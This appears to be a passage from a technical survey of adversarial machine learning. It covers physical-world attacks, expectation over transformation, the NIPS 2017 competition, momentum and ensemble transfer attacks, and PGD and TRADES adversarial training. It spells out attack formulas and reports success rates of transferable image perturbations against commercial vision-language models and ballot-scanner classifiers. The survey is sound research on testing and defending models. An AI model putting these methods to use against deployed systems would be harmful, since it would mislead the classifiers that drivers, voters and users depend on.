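Kurakin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the subtlety of the iterative perturbations. At each step, the program adjusts the pixels based on the classifier's response to the current image. After 20 steps, the perturbation may depend on a precise combination of pixel values that the printer and camera do not reproduce. This would also explain the prefiltered results, since the iterative attacks seem to reach high confidence through these fragile combinations.

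To find out which part of the process destroys adversarial examples, they applied simple digital transformations to 1,000 adversarial images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks. FGSM examples were again the most durable. Brightness changes destroy fewer examples because they shift all the pixels together and leave the pattern of the perturbation intact. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so a perturbation that brightens one pixel and darkens the next largely cancels out.

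The experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that FGSM's perturbations may survive partly because they are larger. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, while the iterative attacks leave many values short of that limit. Two perturbations with the same L-infinity norm can therefore differ greatly in total size.

A small test by Ergezer, Duong and colleagues (2024), in *One Noise to Rule Them All*, gave a similar result. They computed perturbations for some computer-rendered views of five objects and added them to other views of the same objects. At a noise level of 15%, accuracy on these other views fell to 4% with FGSM's noise but only to 32% with BIM's. At the lowest noise levels, neither attack was consistently more effective.

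A perturbation limit of 16 is tiny compared with the changes a camera makes to an image. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. The L-infinity distance between consecutive pictures averaged about 75. Between a digital pattern and a photograph of the same pattern printed on a professional machine, it averaged 221 out of a possible 255. The L-infinity norm records only the largest change to any pixel, so these figures exaggerate the typical change. Even so, with distances this large, it is more surprising that so many FGSM perturbations still fool the classifier after being photographed than that most subtle perturbations fail. FGSM perturbations probably keep working partly because random noise, even when large, seldom changes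 the image in the direction that matters to the classifier.

### Eyeglass frames

At about the same time, Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter (2016) fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. In one test, which *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) illustrates, Bauer wore frames that made the system identify him as the actress Milla Jovovich.

Kurakin and colleagues say their work differs from that of Sharif and colleagues in the limits on the perturbation. Sharif and colleagues could make large changes, but only to the pixels on the eyeglass frames, about 6% of the image, while Kurakin and colleagues could change every pixel, but only slightly. An L-infinity limit of 16 would rule out the frames, and a limit on the altered area would rule out the printed photographs. The frames are also plainly visible, and are inconspicuous only because people wear glasses.

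Sharif and colleagues used a slower attack that searched for one pattern to work across a set of photos, and they corrected for colours a printer cannot reproduce. Kurakin and colleagues made no allowance for printing or photographing. They regarded their results as a lower bound and expected attacks that modelled the camera to do better.

### Expectation over transformation

That expectation was correct, although there was first some evidence the other way. Other researchers found that standard adversarial examples often stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint, and Lu and colleagues (2017) gave their paper the title *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles*. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses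 a range T of transformations t, such as rotations and changes of lighting, and searches for an image x′ that does well on average over all of them:

maximise E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ], with t drawn at random from T

At each step, the program draws a new sample of transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves x′ in the average direction. A perturbation that works from only one angle adds little to the average, so the search tends to find patterns that work from most angles.

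The second term replaces the L-infinity budget, so there is no fixed limit on how much any pixel can change. It measures distance in LAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The distance is between the transformed images, so it reflects what the camera would see. The weight λ determines how much visible change the attacker accepts to make the attack succeed.

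The method extends to solid objects. The attacker controls the texture (the coloured surface of a 3D model), and the transformation renders the model from a random position. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues also attacked Inception v3, with target classes chosen at random. For 1,000 flat images, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average under simulated rotation, rescaling, shifting, lighting changes and noise. For 200 combinations of a simulated 3D object and a target, the average was 83.4%. They then added printing errors and camera noise to the simulation, let the light vary from half to double its normal strength, and had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour. They photographed each object 100 times from many sides. The classifier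 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31, and labelled it correctly in 10.

The attack by Athalye and colleagues went far beyond what Kurakin and colleagues achieved, since it had to produce one particular label from almost any viewing direction. However, a wider range of views requires a larger perturbation, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that some of their perturbations are noticeable. They still required that a person be able to recognise the object.

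### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

*AdvScene* (2026) describes EOT as still the common way to prepare an attack for the physical world, and mentions clothing, camouflage and eyeglasses among the things researchers have since turned into adversarial examples. Most of these attacks have no L-infinity budget. They use a patch, which limits the area the attacker can change. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that there is little or no limit on how far the colours inside the patch can change.

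Printed patches can fool research classifiers even when the attacker designed them on a different model. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two printed bars covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four ordinary classifiers, each given photos from four distances, classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. With the paper's proposed defence, they classified it correctly in 12.

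Commercial products have been harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models on sale in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although some attacks worked every time on a particular car. One likely reason for the low rate is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. A fake sign therefore has to be detected only once, while an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it.

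Demonstrations outside the laboratory need similar caution. In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen had a Toyota with a high-contrast pattern driven past a Flock surveillance camera, reportedly without causing an alert. But Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* notes that he has not published the camera's alert logs, and that his published scores come from simulated printing and filming. The best score against a detector taken from a real camera was 148 missed detections in 240 trials.

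The L-infinity budget is still used when the printed object has to look unaltered. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) imagined a dishonest printer who adds faint noise to the bubbles that voters fill in, so that the scanner's classifier labels a bubble as marked when it looks empty to the voter. They trained six classifiers of their own, since manufacturers have not published theirs, and attacked them with an iterative method at budgets from 4/255 upwards.

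At 16/255, all six classifiers misclassified every blank bubble in the digital files. After the same bubbles had been printed on a laser printer and scanned on an office scanner, accuracy was still 0% for a linear support vector machine and 13.6% for one vision transformer, but it was 84.4% for another transformer, 96.2% for a residual network, and 100% for two other convolutional networks. As in the 2016 experiment, success on the digital files poorly predicted success on paper. The attack did not account for the printer, which prints grey as patterns of black dots and so destroys much of the perturbation.

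Mahmood and colleagues calculate that even if only 10% of the doctored bubbles registered as votes, a two-point lead could become a half-point defeat. They assume that 12% of voters leave the contest blank and that 30% of voters whose ballots the scanner rejects as double-marked submit them anyway.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio judged a perturbation budget of 8/255 to be imperceptible on a screen and 16/255 imperceptible on paper, because printing hides part of the noise from people too.

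## ImageNet-scale training and the NIPS 2017 competition

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended it to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They used Inception v3, the classifier from their earlier experiments with printed photographs, and kept the same maximum perturbation of 16 brightness steps out of 255. Google Brain, where Kurakin and Bengio worked, adopted this limit for the public NIPS 2017 competition, and many attacks on commercial systems still use it.

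### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained on 50 machines, each working through batches of 32 images. In every batch, the program replaced 16 images with adversarial versions. The loss gave these less weight than the clean ones:

loss = (sum over 16 clean images + 0.3 × sum over 16 adversarial images) / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

Adversarial images therefore made up half of the batch but only 23% of the loss. Networks trained with a single perturbation budget ε resisted only perturbations of that size, so the program drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each image, with small values more likely than large ones.

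They made the training images with a one-step version of the least-likely-class method from their printed-photograph experiments. The table gives top-1 accuracy with and without this training.

| Attack | Training | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least-likely class | Standard | 78.4% | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| One step, least-likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
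| BIM | Standard | 78.3% | 31.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | Standard | 78.3% | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training worked very well against the one-step attack but was almost useless against iterative attacks at ε = 16. It lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point.

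A one-step attack tries only one point in the cube of permitted images. The network can learn to classify that point correctly while remaining vulnerable elsewhere in the cube. It can even learn a gradient at the clean image that directs the step to a point it classifies correctly. An iterative attack also uses gradients at later points, so it can still find the remaining errors. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues later noted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that adversarial training tends to overfit to the attack used in training and often produces gradient masking, in which errors remain but the gradient no longer leads to them.

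Kurakin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on iterative examples, but it took a lot of computation, gave no robustness and reduced accuracy on clean images. They suspected the network was too small. When they doubled the number of filters in each layer and trained on one-step examples, accuracy under one-step attacks came close to accuracy on clean images. Larger networks mostly did better against iterative attacks too, but their accuracy under these attacks always stayed well below their accuracy on clean images.

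### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% on FGSM images, depending on ε.

They called the cause label leaking. FGSM follows the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. Because FGSM takes only one step, the pattern is simple enough for the network to learn to recognise. The network can then infer the correct label from the perturbation, which doesn't help against an attacker who builds the perturbation differently.

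They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect disappeared when they used the least-likely class, which does not require the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because these attacks produce perturbations that are more varied and harder to predict.

For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own top prediction. Training on examples made this way worked poorly. After 90,000 steps, the network reached 40.0% accuracy on FGSM images at ε = 16, barely above the 36.7% of a network with no adversarial training. A network trained on examples that targeted the least-likely class reached 72.2%.

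They also retested the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 and found that it leaked labels too. Nobody had noticed because, at ε = 0.3, it leaked only 79 of 10,000 labels, too few to raise accuracy on attacked digits above accuracy on clean ones.

### Three tracks and one rule

Label leaking shows how badly a defence can be overrated when its designers also choose the attack. Google Brain organised a competition at NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, so that independent teams would attack each other's work. The final round had three tracks, with 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The attacks were programs that altered photographs but could not query the defences, and the targeted ones were given a target class for each photograph. The defences were classifiers that had to label the altered photographs correctly.

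The organisers collected new photographs that fitted the ImageNet classes, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round. Their program split the secret images into batches of 100 and gave each batch a budget drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Each attack received a batch and its budget, and had 500 seconds to return the altered images.

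The program then clipped every returned image to the permitted range, as BIM does after each step, so a team could gain nothing by exceeding the limit.

The published scores imply that 145 attacks and 105 defences processed every image, which makes 725,000 adversarial images and about 76 million classifications. Nobody could have checked by eye that each adversarial image still showed its original subject. The competition instead relied on the norm, assuming that the original label was still correct if no pixel value had moved by more than ε. The same limit applied to every team, whatever its method.

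The competition needed a norm limit to allow automatic projection, but an L2 limit would have allowed it too. The L-infinity norm was convenient because FGSM and BIM, which most teams were likely to start from, already used it. The drawback, which Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge in the competition report, is that a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to the background, even if a person finds the result easy to recognise.

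### Average and worst-case scores

A defence's score was the share of adversarial images it classified correctly, averaged over all the attacks. After the competition, the organisers also calculated each defence's lowest accuracy against any one attack.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
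| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average can hide a bad failure against a single attack because each attack counts for so little. A defence that scored 96% against 144 attacks and 11.8% against the last would still average 95.4%. The average is the right figure for someone who expects a random attack from the competition, but an attacker who knows which attack works will use it every time. Against such an attacker, the defence in 24th place was by far the best.

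Even the worst-case column overstates how robust the defences are. It covers only the attacks that teams submitted, which were made without access to the defences. It also uses the same attack on every image, whereas an attacker who could choose a different attack for each image would do at least as well and probably better.

The leading defences mostly tried to remove or disrupt the perturbation before classifying the image. TsAIL, a Tsinghua University team, trained a second network to predict the perturbation and subtract it, using 20,000 ImageNet photographs distorted by FGSM and BIM. The team trained this network by comparing the classifier's internal responses to the cleaned and original images, which worked better than comparing their pixels. The team iyswim resized and padded each image at random and averaged the predictions over 30 versions, which raised the average score of an adversarially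 trained network from 77.3% to 92.4%. erko's entry smoothed the image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Kurakin and colleagues warn that defences based on cleaning the image have failed against attackers who know about them, though they are useful against other attackers.

### Why momentum and ensembles improve transfer

Since the attackers could not see the defences, they needed adversarial examples that would transfer from one model to another. Earlier results suggested that this would favour weak attacks. Kurakin and colleagues had made adversarial examples at ε = 16 on one copy of Inception v3 and tested them on a second copy trained from a different random start. Of the examples that fooled the first copy, 56% of those made with FGSM also fooled the second, compared with 46% for BIM and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class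 method. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network. They found this somewhat reassuring because the attacks that their training could not stop were also the least likely to transfer.

TsAIL's attack removed much of that comfort. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe how it adds a running total of past gradients, called momentum, to BIM:

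gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by the L1 norm puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep. The attack transferred best with μ near 1, and at exactly 1 the total is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so the perturbation cannot exceed ε.

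Suppose the rescaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, 2, −1 and 2 at four successive steps, in some small unit. BIM uses only the sign of the current gradient, so it moves the value up, up, down and up. With momentum, each step follows the sign of the running total, which is 3, 5, 4 and then 6, so the value moves up every time.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect with ten steps at ε = 16, on 1,000 images that all the networks classified correctly when clean. These are the shares of adversarial images made on Inception v3 that fooled each network:

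| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| BIM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

Dong and colleagues' explanation is that networks trained on the same task have similar class boundaries, but each also has small pockets of error that the others lack. BIM follows the source network's gradient so closely that the image can end up in one of these pockets. Momentum keeps the direction steadier and can carry the image past them. Dong and colleagues confirmed that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They also mention a simpler possibility, that a steady direction makes the perturbation larger in the L2 norm.

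A perturbation that fools several source networks is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of any one of them. Dong and colleagues therefore averaged the logits of several networks and attacked the average as if it were one network. When they attacked Inception v3 from a single other network, BIM succeeded on 27% to 38% of images. With three source networks, it succeeded on 72.1%, and momentum raised this to 87.9%. Networks with adversarial training were harder to fool, but the combined attack still succeeded on 23% to 40% of images.

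Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the source networks as the training data and success on an unseen network as accuracy on new data. More data and momentum both tend to help a model generalise, so it makes sense that more source networks and momentum help an attack transfer.

In the competition, TsAIL's untargeted attack used eight source networks and fooled the defences on 78.2% of images on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. Its worst-case score, against the defence that resisted it best, was 13.6%. Sangxia Huang's attack came second with 77.7% but had the highest worst-case score of any attack, 34.1%. It also targeted an ensemble, but averaged the gradient over random distortions of the image, much as expectation over transformation does.

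Targeted attacks did much worse. TsAIL won the targeted track with 40.2%, and every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence. The team had seen no transfer in its targeted tests, so it aimed at several widely used public networks instead. Its successes probably came largely from defences built on those networks.

### Commercial vision-language models

By 2026, researchers could make targeted attacks transfer to commercial vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,000 photographs from the NIPS competition with a randomly chosen target photograph. Using five open models as sources, they altered each competition photograph by at most 16/255 so that its internal representation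 resembled that of its target. They then asked commercial models to describe the altered photographs. An attack succeeded if another language model compared a commercial model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target and rated their similarity at least 0.5 out of 1.

The average success rate was 75.0% on six commercial models. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer ones and averaged 66.7%, with 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In a smaller test on the original six models, a median filter like the one in erko's defence reduced the success rate from 85.5% to 60.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the targeted scores of 2017, because it is easier to make a model give a description that shares the target's main subject than to make it choose one exact label out of a thousand.

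The two ideas behind TsAIL's attack, momentum and the use of several source models, still make attacks more successful. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran a similar test on three commercial models and found an average success rate of 60% with momentum and 38% without it. When they used one source model instead of three, the success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6.

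Success also depends heavily on the budget. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates on six commercial models of 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. The competition spread its images over budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, but the main results in all three papers use 16/255. Nie and colleagues measure imperceptibility by the average L1 and L2 size of their perturbations, which shows how much the pixels change but not whether a person would notice.

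## Madry and colleagues' training against the worst case

Kurakin and colleagues had trained an ImageNet classifier on images from an iterative attack and gained no robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a similar method on the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their networks kept much of their accuracy under every white-box attack they tested. Other researchers adopted their training method and their perturbation budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

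### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues minimise the average of the largest loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations, all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The maximisation inside the brackets is an attack, which changes the image while holding the parameters fixed. The minimisation outside is training, which changes the parameters to reduce the worst loss that a permitted perturbation can cause.

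Objectives of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 version of their paper that three papers had applied such an objective to adversarial examples in 2015. Those papers mainly approximated the maximum with a single step, much as FGSM training does.

The formula sets a goal that does not depend on any particular attack. Suppose the largest cross-entropy loss anywhere in the cube around an image is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The network then gives the correct class a probability above one half at every point in the cube, so no attack within the budget, known or unknown, can change the label. However, the large loss that an attack finds may not be the largest in the cube.

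### One training step

Mądry and colleagues search for the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, describe it as the basic iterative method started from a random point within the budget. For CIFAR-10, the budget is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack takes seven steps of size 2. One training step goes as follows:

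1. The program takes a batch of images and adds a random change between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every value by 2 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. It projects the result back into the cube by clipping each value, as BIM does.
4. It repeats the sign step and the projection until it has taken seven steps.
5. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered images, with their correct labels, and updates the parameters as in ordinary training.

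Each update uses only adversarial images, whereas Goodfellow and Kurakin had mixed clean and adversarial images. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass, so a seven-step attack makes training take about eight times as long. The MNIST attack uses 40 steps of 0.01, so training takes about 41 times as long.

Kannan and colleagues credit the random start for the success of PGD training where BIM training had failed, but it can't be the whole explanation. When they tried PGD training on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/255, accuracy under the strongest white-box attack was only 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for Kurakin's earlier method.

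### What Danskin's theorem justifies

The parameter update needs a justification, because the worst perturbation itself depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, supplies one. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss over all permitted perturbations of one image. If the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then:

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ J(θ, x + δ*, y)

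The program can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual.

Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so their gradient jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on such a point. PGD also finds only local maxima, but they argue that the theorem still holds within a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least lowers the loss there. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves a convergence guarantee for a variant of the method that checks how close the inner search has come to a maximum.

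A worse problem arises when perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues derived from the theorem that the gradient at any one worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues found a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). To see how the claim can fail, suppose an image has two perturbations with losses 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b, and the parameters a and b are both 0, so the losses are equal. A gradient step on the first loss that lowers a by 0.1 and b by 0.2 reduces that loss to 0.5 but raises the other to 1.3, so the worst case is now worse. A smaller step in the same direction would also make it worse, whereas lowering a alone would have reduced both losses.

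Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected method, which gained robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's values), and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) that alternating between attack and training may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The evidence for PGD training is therefore mostly experimental.

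### 100,000 random starts

To find out whether PGD gets close to the maximum, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and ran the attack from 100,000 random points in the cube around each one. For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The perturbations, however, lay about as far apart as random points in the cube, at nearly 90 degrees to one another. The loss thus seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, so it matters little which one the attack reaches.

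Ten images are a small sample, though, and the experiment shows only where gradient steps lead. If only a very small region leads to a much higher peak, all 100,000 runs could miss it. On the full MNIST test set, increasing the number of starts from one to 20, with 100 steps each, lowered the trained network's accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%.

Mądry and colleagues conclude that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order adversary is an attacker who uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the image. They conjecture that no such attacker will find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all of them. This would include most black-box attackers, who can at best estimate the gradient from the network's outputs. The idea resembles the standard guarantee in cryptography, which covers only attackers with limited computing power.

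The conjecture does not rule out adversarial examples inside the cube that gradient-based attacks fail to find. It also applies only to the chosen set S, not to larger budgets or other norms.

### Results and public challenges

The table gives the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks. The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 starts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
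|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The same CIFAR-10 network, trained with FGSM instead, scored 95.1% on FGSM images but 0.0% on PGD images. Its FGSM score was higher than its 90.3% on clean images, which is the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had found.

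The PGD-trained networks classified every training image correctly under the PGD attack. The optimisation therefore worked well, despite gaps in the theory, and the 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 mainly reflects a failure to generalise to new images.

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack both networks. At first they kept the parameters secret and accepted only black-box attacks. After releasing the parameters, they ranked white-box attacks too. On the *mnist challenge* (2017) leaderboard, accuracy started at 89.62% under PGD with 50 restarts, and the best attack by August 2021 had lowered it only to 88.00%. On the *cifar10 challenge* (2017) leaderboard, it fell from 47.04% under 20-step PGD to 44.71% by August 2018. The stronger attacks had found only a few adversarial examples that PGD missed. Other defences did much worse under scrutiny. According to Kannan and colleagues,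 when Athalye and colleagues tried to break a series of defences in 2018, PGD training was the only one of its kind they did not break.

### Why robust networks need to be larger

A simple boundary may separate the images of two classes. A robust boundary must also keep the whole cube around each image on the correct side, which generally requires a more complicated shape and a network large enough to represent it. The smallest MNIST networks, which had only two filters in the first layer, learned to recognise digits when trained on clean images but gave every image the same label when trained with PGD.

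On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a PGD-trained network ten times as wide. Accuracy on clean images rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The extra capacity mostly recovered clean accuracy that the smaller network had lost to adversarial training.

### Outside the training budget

The training objective includes only perturbations inside the cube. When Mądry and colleagues attacked the MNIST network with larger perturbations, its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3.

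The network's first layer suggests why. Only three of its 32 filters had any effect, and each had a single non-zero weight. These three had become thresholds, which output zero for any pixel darker than a certain level. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, so a threshold above that level erases the change, but a larger budget can push the pixel past the threshold. Thresholds alone are not enough. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. No classifier could succeed at a budget above 0.5, because the attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

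The norm determines which images the attacker can reach. On MNIST, the L-infinity cube lets each pixel change by up to 0.3, so its corners lie at an L2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from the original image. However, changing a single pixel by more than 0.3 leaves the cube, so robustness throughout the cube guarantees robustness only to L2 perturbations of up to 0.3.

Mądry and colleagues found that the MNIST network still had good accuracy against L2 attacks of size 4.5, which can confuse people too. But they tested with PGD, and a threshold has no gradient for pixels below it, so the attack may have missed adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) makes the more cautious claim that adversarial training is effective at least against the norm used in training.

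### How 0.3 and 8/255 became defaults

Mądry and colleagues say that the set S should capture perceptual similarity, and they adopt the L-infinity norm because earlier work had used it. They add that "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity are an important direction for future research." They do not use human vision to justify either 0.3 or 8/255. Their MNIST budget is close to Goodfellow's 0.25, and later work showed that a perturbation of 0.3 can change which digit a person sees.

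The challenges required every submission to stay within 0.3 or 8/255, and the public code included a program that checked this. Researchers with a new defence had good reason to keep the same budgets, since a result at 6/255 could not be compared with the published 45.8%. Kannan and colleagues copied the MNIST attack exactly, including its budget, step size and 40 steps. They say they chose the L-infinity norm because it suits benchmarks, and that realistic attackers would probably do something else. Croce and colleagues later adopted 8/255 for their CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

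### Accuracy against robustness

PGD training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that such a loss may be unavoidable, and proves that it is for an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each example in the task has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. The weak features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average just above zero when the label is +1 and just below zero when it is −1.

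Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 times the label. One weak feature predicts the label hardly better than chance, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which gives the mean the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The same attacker cannot reverse the strong feature, because it is either +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

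Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier, however much data it is trained on, can be highly accurate both on clean examples and under attack. If its error on clean examples is at most e, its accuracy under attack is at most 19e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. To exceed 95% on clean examples, a classifier must use the weak features to correct the strong one when it is wrong. But after the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so the classifier also goes against the strong feature when it is right.

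The theorem assumes a task in which no classifier is both very accurate and robust. Classifying photographs may not be such a task, since people recognise them despite small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD training at 8/255 reduced clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. Either the trade-off in the theorem or a network that is too small could explain this drop.

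They also found a benefit of PGD training. When they attacked PGD-trained networks with much larger budgets than in training, the altered images often looked like real members of another class, whereas for standard networks they looked like noisy versions of the original. Training within an L-infinity budget had apparently made the networks rely more on features people can see, even though the norm is a poor measure of what people notice.

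### TRADES

If robustness costs accuracy, it is useful to be able to choose how much of one to give up for the other. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean images that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For Mądry's CIFAR-10 network under 20-step PGD, the natural error is 12.7% and the boundary error is 41.5%, for a total of 54.2%.

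Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

minimise over θ: E[ J(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of J(f(x), f(x′)) ]

f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean image, x′ is any image within the budget, and J is the cross-entropy between its two arguments. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β.) The left term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right term penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and altered images, which pushes the boundary away from the data. Mądry's objective compares the altered image with the correct label, so it combines the two aims and has no setting to balance them.

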